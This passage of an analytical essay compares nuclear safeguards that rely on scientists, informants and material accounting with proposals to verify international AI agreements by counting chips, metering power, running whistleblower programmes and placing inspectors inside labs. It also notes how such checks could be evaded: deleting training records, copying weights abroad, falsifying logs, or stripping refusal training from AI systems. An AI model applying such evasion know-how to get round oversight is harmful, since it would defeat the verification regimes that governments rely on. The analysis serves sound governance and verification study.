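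When few people are guilty, the likely error rate could mean that most of those flagged are innocent. Orlansky cites a prediction from 1941 that skilled operators would be correct about 80% of the time. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 scientists, 10 of whom know of a violation, and the test is right 80% of the time for both groups. It will flag 8 of the 10, along with 198 of the 990 who know nothing.

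Orlansky answered that inspectors would need only leads, and that a lead becomes significant when it appears in several people. If inspectors test 20 people at one laboratory, about 4 will fail by chance if all are innocent, and about 16 will fail if all know of a violation. But this reasoning assumes that the errors are independent, and a government could train a whole laboratory to mislead the machine. It could also keep the people on the inspectors' list ignorant of the project.

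Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, revived these ideas after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that instruments could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not their elimination, because even a few hidden weapons would give a state great power. He wanted the treaty to require each country to make reporting a legal right and duty. He also wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and note when people changed jobs or stopped publishing.

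Tracking of this kind has worked at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, although he could not tell from the missing papers how far the work had progressed. A government that knew about such a register could also hide a weapons program by having its scientists keep publishing harmless work.

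### Why governments did not adopt these proposals

The early proposals were part of a debate about general disarmament, and interest in them faded when that debate failed. Portnoy found that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored popular reporting since then. The most persistent objection was that no major power would let its citizens decide when to be disloyal. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had severe penalties for revealing defence secrets. Portnoy thought that even if they repealed those laws, informants would still have to fear informal punishment and their neighbours' contempt.

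Some leaders claimed to be open to the idea. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors. Khrushchev replied that he would sign such a proposal at any time, but nobody tested his offer in a treaty.

A government could also discredit the system by flooding it with false reports. As a precedent for handling them, Portnoy cited the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95% without asking the accused government to respond. But wrongly rejecting or accepting an arms report could leave a bomb undiscovered or cause an international crisis.

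The method may also be least reliable under a total ban on nuclear weapons, where Rotblat most wanted to use it. He expected a secret nuclear programme to need many specialists, at least one of whom would probably report it. Portnoy agreed about large arsenals, but thought a small group of scientists and politicians could evade a total ban by assembling three or four warheads. Such a group would need to have the plutonium or highly enriched uranium already, because producing it would involve many more people. Informants would therefore be more useful for finding a hidden enrichment plant than for finding a few hidden bombs.

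*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, attributes the idea's decline to American fears of spying and to the development of surveillance aircraft and satellites. Satellites could monitor large weapons plants without anyone having to betray a government. Rotblat later revived the idea, but when non-nuclear states negotiated the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, they did not agree on a proposed "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who reported violations. Private groups now do some of the monitoring Rotblat had in mind, but they mostly study satellite images and other public data. Most are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at countries that Western governments already distrust.

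### Tacit knowledge and the price of know-how

The case for tracking scientists is stronger if their skills are scarce. The Nth Country Experiment suggested that a few good physicists could design a bomb from public sources, but some sociologists have since argued that the experiment makes the work look easier than it is.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the history of several weapons programmes and interviewed designers. The designers said they relied on judgement because calculations could not fully settle whether a new design would work. Newcomers learned this judgement by working alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented". A state that wanted them later would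 have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

In a summary for The Independent, they gave an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

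The wait for plutonium may explain the delay in Britain's first bomb better than a lack of skill does. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, while Los Alamos had needed a little over two years from its opening. But Britain also had to build reactors and a reprocessing plant, and it tested its bomb within months of separating its first plutonium.

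The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons laboratories offer some evidence on whether the skills fade. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that the laboratories have trained a new generation of weapons scientists using supercomputers and plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement. The skill can apparently survive without full tests, but the United States has had to keep whole laboratories running to preserve it.

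Biological weapons are a better test of whether know-how is easy to acquire, because their ingredients reproduce. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and examines smaller programmes. Even with documents and experienced staff, the Soviet programme struggled for years to make a process developed at one site work at another. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. If the ingredients had been the only obstacle, both should have found the work much easier.

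Ouagrham-Gormley also found that secrecy slows learning, because it keeps staff from sharing what they know and makes it harder to recruit help. This suggests that material accountancy may make know-how harder to acquire, because inspectors who visit every declared plant force a state that wants a bomb to work in secret, where its engineers will probably learn more slowly.

These studies undermine the claim that anyone with the material could easily build a weapon. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists enriched uranium or plutonium alongside physicists, chemists, processing plants and institutions able to manage a large project. A state needs all of them, and the skills may take longer to acquire than a list of degrees suggests. But an inspector can compare opening and closing stocks only for the uranium and plutonium.

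### Interviews in Iraq

The Security Council's terms after the 1991 war let inspectors question Iraqi officials and scientists, but that right alone did not get them honest answers. Iraqi officials at first denied having an enrichment programme. A defector had told American officials about the equipment for electromagnetic separation, so inspectors knew what to look for, and in late June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying it away. The photographs made further denial pointless, and Iraq admitted to the programme in early July.

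In September another team found documents showing that Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon, which inspectors could not have established by measuring uranium. When the team refused to give the documents back, Iraqi forces kept it in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraqi officials objected particularly to the removal of personnel files, which named the people in the programme.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes and defected to Jordan in August 1995. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it disclosed its crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel and directed inspectors to boxes of documents it had put on a farm. Inspectors had worked in Iraq for four years without learning of that programme.

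By 2002 the United States was accusing Iraq of rebuilding its programmes, and the Security Council gave inspectors the widest interview rights they have ever had. Resolution 1441 entitled them to interview anyone they chose without Iraqi observers, and to take people abroad for interviews with their families.

Few private interviews took place, and nobody left the country to be interviewed. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the American-led invasion, Hans Blix reported that his inspectors, who dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. The IAEA reported that in the previous ten days it had held two interviews without an escort or a tape recorder. Before that, its interviewees had insisted on recording the conversation and keeping the tape.

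A scientist who knew of no weapons could still refuse to meet inspectors alone, for fear that officials would suspect him of talking. A tape of the interview protected him because he could prove what he had said. Leaving Iraq with his wife and children would not have protected his parents or cousins. For the same reasons, inspectors could not tell whether a scientist who denied everything was telling the truth or was afraid.

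Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, kept centrifuge drawings and parts hidden throughout these inspections. He had buried them in his Baghdad garden in 1991, and he gave them to the Americans in June 2003, after Saddam's government had fallen. The drawings and parts could have helped Iraq restart its work, but they were not evidence that it had done so. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme, which matched what the IAEA had found before the war.

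Governments also misjudged the witnesses they had. Kamel told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was broadly correct, but American officials later cited his defection as a reason to distrust Iraq and left out that part of his evidence. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, falsely described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the United States used his account in its case for war. Nobody could repeat his supposed observations the way a second laboratory can retest a uranium sample, and American intelligence officers had hardly any direct access to him.

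### Keeping scientists from moving

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their salaries or saw them shrink, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. That centre and a similar one in Kyiv paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries, and their grants eventually reached tens of thousands of people.

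This may be the largest attempt to control proliferation through people, and it offered scientists a living rather than watching them. Western governments also learned from grant applications who worked where and on what. But nobody could measure the result as inspectors measure a stock of plutonium, because a scientist who stayed at home might have stayed anyway.

In a study published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go. This is some evidence in favour of the grant programme, but the survey recorded what people said they would consider rather than what they did, and grant-holders may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

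The programmes also had trouble identifying weapons scientists. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, examined 97 projects in a related programme run by the Department of Energy and found that more than half of the scientists in them had not claimed any weapons experience. Some were too young to have worked in the Soviet programme. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the organisation moved to Kazakhstan.

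A. Q. Khan's career shows what the centres were meant to prevent, though he left the Netherlands long before they existed. His Dutch employer became suspicious of him in 1975 and moved him away from centrifuge work. The authorities suspected him too, but by then he had learned what he needed. He left for Pakistan that December with knowledge of centrifuge designs and a good idea of which companies made the parts. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

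His customers found that designs and parts were not enough. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings and components from the network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a sizeable group of machines until 2006. The head of its nuclear organisation later said that early centrifuges had broken because technicians handled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces that unbalanced the machines. Libya ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges but never operated a plant. Politics and shortages of parts also slowed both countries, so tacit knowledge explains only some of the delay.

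Informants helped expose the network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the manufacture of centrifuge parts for it in Malaysia, has said he passed information to the CIA. In October 2003 American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying some of those parts to Libya, and two months later Libya agreed to give up its programme. The IAEA could not have recruited an agent inside the network, because it depends on governments' consent and has no power to run spies.

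### Iran's scientists

The IAEA has also tried to question Iranian scientists, with limited success. It wanted to ask Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and military officer, about a research centre he had led, because it suspected the centre's work had a military purpose. Iran refused. UN Security Council Resolution 1747 of March 2007, which imposed sanctions on Fakhrizadeh, records the refusal.

The agency learned more from people outside Iran. Its November 2011 report on possible military work in Iran drew on documents from more than ten member states and on its own enquiries. In 2007 a member of Khan's network told the agency that Iran had received information on designing a nuclear explosive. The agency also spoke to a foreign expert who had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He said he had advised on using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds. The agency suspected he had also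 helped Iran with the precisely timed explosives that compress the core of a bomb.

In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. Iran denied this. Accounting for Iran's declared nuclear material could hardly have revealed the project, because most of the work the agency described used no nuclear material.

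Other governments treated the scientists as targets. Attackers killed four Iranians with links to the nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel for these attacks. In June 2025 Israel openly killed nuclear scientists in their homes during its strikes on Iran. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 were dead, including physicists, chemists and engineers. One of them was Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's nuclear organisation who had survived an attack in 2010.

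Zarka claimed that losing the whole group had set the programme back by years. This is plausible if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, since the dead included experienced people who might have trained others. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialises in proliferation, thought the effect would be temporary because the blueprints would survive and less qualified successors would eventually manage. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear weapons, considered fissile material decisive because the rest is reasonably well known. He suspected that the attackers also wanted to frighten others away from such work, and asked whether they would go on to kill physics students.

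Killing scientists before 2025 did not prevent Iran from expanding its enrichment programme. The number of centrifuges installed in Iran roughly doubled between early 2010 and late 2013, even though scientists were killed in those years. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death. The killings may have hampered weapon design, but outsiders have no reliable measure of Iran's skill in that field before or after the attacks, so Zarka's estimate is no easier to check than Fitzpatrick's.

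The killings have also made interviews harder to arrange. Iranian officials have repeatedly accused the IAEA of helping to expose the victims. Whether or not the charge is true, it gives Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep its scientists away from inspectors. Scientists whose colleagues were killed also have reason to avoid being listed. Any register of the kind Rotblat proposed would now have to be kept from governments that might use it to choose targets.

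### Why people remained a secondary source

Questioning or tracking scientists has helped inspectors in nearly every serious investigation, but they have never been able to base routine safeguards on it. Knowledge has no unit of measurement and spreads by teaching, so no figure like material unaccounted for (MUF) could show that some of it had gone to a secret plant.

Peaceful and military skills also overlap. The expert on industrial diamonds knew about timed explosions, and an engineer who keeps centrifuges running for a power programme can do the same for a weapons programme. If inspectors questioned everyone with relevant skills, they would learn little from most of them, and the countries with the largest civil industries would bear most of the burden.

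The state under inspection usually employs the witness, decides whether he may travel and can punish his family. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to interview staff at a plant, but only with representatives of the state present. Governments will evidently accept some questioning, which weakens the claim that it is politically impossible, but they have not accepted routine private questioning.

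Scientists also have rights that can limit how they are questioned. In many countries, people may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. Baker lists privacy rights and the wish to avoid new legislation among the pressures on negotiators of nuclear inspections. A treaty that compelled scientists to answer would require new laws and exceptions to existing ones, even in countries that don't intend to build a bomb.

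A measurement may show that a plant has enriched uranium to 60%, but not who ordered it or what the uranium was for. People who worked on the programme may be able to explain both. In South Africa and Libya, former staff and their records helped inspectors reconstruct programmes that had already ended. Both governments had decided to cooperate, so the staff could speak without defying them.

Weapon design is the largest gap in material accounting. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries banned several kinds of design work, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said the agency had limited tools for checking this part of the agreement, and Russia disputed that the agency had any mandate to check it. A simulation uses no uranium and can run on an ordinary computer, so inspectors would probably learn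 of it only from a document or somebody who had worked on it.

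## Three views on whether training compute can play the part of fissile material

A simulation of a nuclear explosion can run on an ordinary computer, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of AI chips. Some researchers think governments could track those chips much as the IAEA tracks plutonium and uranium. Critics reply that AI has no counterpart to fissile material. A proposal from August 2026 would instead station foreign inspectors inside AI companies and give them wider access to staff than the IAEA has under any ordinary safeguards agreement.

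### Chips as the countable part of AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for counting chips. It divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, which skilled people combine to produce a model. Of these, only compute depends on something nobody can copy, because a chip can be in only one place at a time.

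They argue that four properties make compute a good point for governments to intervene. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that it is possible to keep a particular buyer from getting them. Compute is also quantifiable. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the machines that print the circuits, and some steps depend on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates governments' nuclear export controls.

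These properties overlap with the conditions that make plutonium worth counting. Chips meet most of those conditions, but the models they produce do not.

| Condition | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, for training a leading model by present methods | Yes, for running the model |
| Hard to make | Yes: few companies can produce advanced chips | Yes the first time, but a copy costs almost nothing |
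| Measurable | Yes, in number and speed, though their past use is harder to establish | Only partly: tests can miss what a model is able to do |
| Detectable | Partly: large data centres are conspicuous, small groups of chips are not | Hardly: they fit on a drive |
| Impossible to copy | Yes | No |

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Just as enrichment plants turn mined uranium into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, data centres use manufactured chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and inspectors could monitor both.

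They concede that the parts do not correspond exactly. A chip processes data much as a centrifuge processes uranium, so it resembles the centrifuge rather than the uranium, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant.

The IAEA's material balance works because plutonium that has gone into a bomb is no longer in the store, but training a model does not use up chips. A data centre could train a forbidden model, delete the records and still show inspectors every chip it had at the start of the year. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips were used for as well as where they are. At an enrichment plant, they can weigh the product and measure its enrichment, but a data centre's product is a file, and the operator can send a copy abroad before inspectors arrive.

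Sastry and colleagues also point out that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, and that many of the IAEA's measuring techniques have no equivalent for chips. They add that the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Information about weapon design is often not enough to produce a bomb, but a person with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the training, and running a model takes much less compute than training it.

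They also expect better chips and algorithms to weaken many controls on compute over time. Such controls may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, rather than whether it spreads. That is a more modest aim than the IAEA's, since the agency does not see its work as giving the world time to prepare for plutonium to become available to everyone.

### Accounting for what the chips did

In the 2023 review of nuclear inspections, Baker also concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties in verifying AI treaties would be no worse than the ones governments had already managed with nuclear treaties. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing the locations of data centres should be no harder. By Baker's rough calculation, direct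 inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation.

The conclusion depends on preparation by both engineers and governments. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets. Baker also wanted governments to start with a limited inspection system, because the strongest nuclear systems had all grown out of weaker ones. States would probably accept fewer burdens for AI treaties than for nuclear ones, because AI security was a fairly low priority for them at the time.

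Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what inspectors would have to establish. Their study is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not yet gone through formal peer review. They adapt a framework used by the IAEA and arrive at four claims that inspectors need to check:

- The company used its chips in the way it declared.
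- That use obeyed the rules.
- The company made no other large-scale use of the same chips.
- Nobody has a large collection of chips that the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors could test a declaration by rerunning randomly chosen parts of a training run on chips they trust and checking whether the results roughly match. The IAEA similarly takes its own measurements instead of relying on the operator's.

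To find undeclared use, inspectors could attach sensors to the chips and record how much power each one draws. Multiplying the energy a chip used by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy gives an estimate of its total work. Inspectors would then subtract the declared work. The remainder would correspond to material unaccounted for (MUF), and it would also contain errors, because a chip's efficiency depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors are best suited to rules under which a small undeclared fraction would not matter much.

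They describe two other technical methods. Devices could record a sample of the data that passes between chips, or security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity. Existing security features are probably vulnerable to hacking, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. At 30,000 dollars each, replacing 4 million would cost 120 billion dollars.

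Companies would also want to protect their models from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive files on a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and guard, in a place where the company controls everything that leaves. The inspectors might learn little more than a yes-or-no answer.

Many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined government. Baker and colleagues would therefore support the accounts with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology. A government that tampered with a sensor would have to involve technicians, and one of them might talk. The IAEA also uses people to support its accounts.

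### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues (2025) turn the idea into treaty articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. They want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

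The draft measures chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Duty under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Report the run in advance, with code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
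| Smaller training runs | Up to 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep it in a declared, monitored facility and list it in a register updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | Any planned transfer | Give 14 days' notice and wait for approval |

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without declaration, cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train a small model, but a prohibited run would be impractical. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

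The limit of 10^24 operations is low by the standards of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The IAEA's significant quantity has a firmer basis because weapon designers know fairly well how much plutonium a bomb needs, although critics dispute the IAEA's figure of 8 kg.

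A low limit also makes measurement errors more serious. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of capacity. In a year it would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if inspectors could measure the total to within 1%, they could still be off by about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a dozen prohibited runs. Power readings alone could not enforce such a limit, just as the yearly material balance alone is not enough at a large reprocessing plant. This is one reason to have on-site inspectors review the code and approve each run.

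The draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the inspections. If researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less compute, the limits would soon be too high. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. Governments would enforce the restrictions partly by interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

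The most detailed plan to treat compute like fissile material therefore also involves watching scientists, which nuclear safeguards mostly avoided. Physicists can publish freely because new theories do not cut the amount of plutonium a bomb needs by a large factor every few years, whereas better algorithms may do that to the compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

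### The objection that AI has no plutonium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in an online magazine, rejects the comparison altogether. It responds to AI company leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had cited the IAEA as a model. It argues that AI has a broad range of uses, has no scarce input and gives a state power in a different way from nuclear weapons.

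Nuclear technology has few uses. It supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and its most important effect on international politics comes from bombs. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry, and even armed forces may use it mostly for work such as supporting decisions. The commentary accepts that AI might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, though in mid-2025 it considered this risk uncertain. But it notes that having more people with physics doctorates would help too, and that governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons.

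Sastry and colleagues had already conceded that a capable model has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium, and they propose monitoring only industrial-scale computing. Baker and colleagues likewise limit inspection to projects that use thousands of chips for months. These limits spare most users of AI, but they don't fully answer the objection, because companies sell the largest models for the widest range of purposes. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% in a country without naval reactors can draw fairly definite conclusions about its purpose, whereas a very large training run might produce a model that is better at office work, hacking or both.

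The commentary mainly argues that AI has no excludable input. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have moved advanced chips past export controls. A few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, dominate chipmaking, but their lead is temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker chips, and companies often profit from making their models widely available.

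The commentary exaggerates this contrast by treating nuclear materials as finite and geographically concentrated. Uranium ore is widespread, and most of the states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. The IAEA also does not depend on a cartel, since it counts the plutonium that Japan separates for itself.

The commentary's evidence mostly concerns denying countries chips, which is a different policy from counting them. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make advanced chips, the United States will lose much of its power to withhold them. Under an agreement that China had joined, inspectors could still count the chips, provided they could enter the new factories. The spread of chipmaking to countries outside the agreement would be a harder problem, much as undeclared centrifuges are for the IAEA.

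The point about models is harder to answer, and Sastry and colleagues largely accept it. The commentary adds that if freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, states will have less reason to acquire large stocks of controlled chips. Watching the few most advanced developers would then miss many important uses. Baker and colleagues reply that inspection should concentrate on the newest capabilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before they spread. That is reasonable if the worst dangers come from new models, but it would not help much against harm from models people have already downloaded.

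The commentary also distinguishes the strategic value of nuclear weapons from that of AI. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its position. AI's value rises gradually with its performance, as it does with aircraft or engines. An inspector can therefore report that a country is close to having a bomb, but AI has no comparable threshold.

Scher and colleagues would dispute this because they regard creating a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that assumption, AI has a threshold too, and it matters more than the nuclear one. The commentary accepts that superintelligence might have such an effect but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Counting compute cannot settle this dispute. Even if AI's value increases gradually, governments could agree on a limit, as they often do for things with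 no natural threshold. However, they would probably find it harder to justify severe measures against a state that slightly exceeded it.

The commentary recommends standards and existing regulators instead of an "IAEA for AI". The examples it wants to follow include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies suit products that companies want people to trust. They offer less help with a government secretly training a model, which is the case advocates of compute accounting have in mind.

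### Inspectors inside the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, also in AI Frontiers, appeared on 5 August 2026, a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call. The article starts from the weakness of the technical methods. Sceptics thought a slowdown would have to wait years for secure monitoring devices, because a government might extract a chip's secret keys or use lasers to corrupt its memory.

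The article proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the equipment. According to the article, most of the necessary records already exist, because AI companies log their experiments and often record what employees type and see on their screens. Inspectors could use AI to search these records for signs of a violation.

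With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that a count of chips could not. The main concern is AI that designs its own successors faster than people can supervise. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most compute are research into new capabilities, limit how long AI agents work by themselves, and ensure that a person decides when to start a training run. While a FLOP limit treats all training runs of the same size alike, inspectors could also allow a company to train an existing model for medicine, for instance, but not for general computer use.

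Whole-lab inspection covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about, so the article also proposes counting chips. The main chip producers would hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the chips in declared projects. They would also check satellite images and electricity use. Without such a count, inspectors could read every message at a declared company while the government trained a model somewhere else, much as Iraq enriched uranium in buildings that IAEA inspectors did not visit.

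A much weaker version has some support from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. Such pledges may get staff used to having outsiders around. But a company can withdraw a pledge, and promises by two American companies don't give the United States any information about laboratories in China.

Baker and colleagues describe a narrower way to use staff as a source. A company would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors had secured. All visits would last the same time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could read the company's declarations on a screen hidden from both sides' officials, and tell the inspectors if a declaration did not match the work. They could not hand over code or models. They might receive money for confirmed reports,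 and asylum if they needed it. Such payments have a domestic precedent in the US, where the Securities and Exchange Commission reported awards of about 600 million dollars to whistleblowers in 2023.

The number of possible witnesses is fairly large. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254. These lists probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centres. Melman made the same argument about missiles in 1958. A government could still limit a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Baker and colleagues do not claim to know how often these methods would succeed.

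### Secrets, pressure and automated research

The case for whole-lab inspection is least convincing on trade secrets. The *AI Frontiers* article plays down their loss because spies and hackers can already steal much of what AI companies know. But an inspector with access to the code and messages could lawfully read them every day, whereas a thief takes only what he can reach before being stopped. The country with the better laboratories would give up more. West Germany and Japan, whose companies stood to lose much less than AI companies would, held out for strict limits on what nuclear inspectors could see.

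The article's historical precedent also favors counting. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads. Baker found that these inspections mostly involved simple measurement. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build one, but he cannot check a researcher's work log without learning something about the research. The precedent therefore supports admitting foreign inspectors to sensitive places more than it supports letting them read everything there.

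Pressure on staff could be as serious as it was for the Iraqi scientists who refused private interviews in 2003. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors might face prosecution at home, and an American who spoke to Chinese inspectors might be suspected of spying. Regular visits of equal length would improve on the Iraqi arrangements by hiding who had talked, but they would not protect anyone if only a few people knew the secret revealed. Asylum might protect an engineer but leave his parents in the country he fled.

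Whole-lab inspection depends less on the courage of staff than interviews do, because inspectors could read the laboratory's records. But the company creates those records, and a government could order it to falsify them. IAEA inspectors check a plant's books by measuring its nuclear material. Inspectors in a laboratory could similarly compare its records with the number of chips and the power they used, so chip counts would be useful even with whole-lab inspection.

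If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people who could witness it and object. Scher and colleagues note that by 2025 some large technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code, but these were the companies' own claims, and writing code does not necessarily involve choosing what to investigate. Baker and colleagues expect some human witnesses to remain, including the leaders who order the work, the staff who supervise it and the crews who build the data centres. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but the people running a secret project could remove that training.

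Automated research might be easier to trace through records, because AI agents work through computers that can log each step. Whole-lab inspection is meant to restrict automated research, so it could preserve some of the human witnesses it relies on, but only if it began before automation had gone far. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this loss of witnesses, because a reprocessing plant has always needed people who know what it is for.

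AI systems that replace researchers also run on chips, so automation weakens the case for watching people more than the case for watching compute. But if better algorithms let a small cluster do what a large one does now, chip counts would lose much of their value, and even inspectors who examine whole labs would have trouble ruling out a hidden project. Advocates of compute accounting expect the need for large amounts of compute to last long enough for the accounting to be useful, and critics doubt it. They also disagree about whether inspectors could count the world's AI chips accurately enough to notice if some were missing.

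## Whether powerful AI will go on needing large amounts of compute

A fission bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium because neutrons escape from too small a piece before they can split other nuclei. Designers can reduce the amount by compressing the metal harder, but physics limits how far they can go. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. The requirement falls whenever researchers find better training methods or data.

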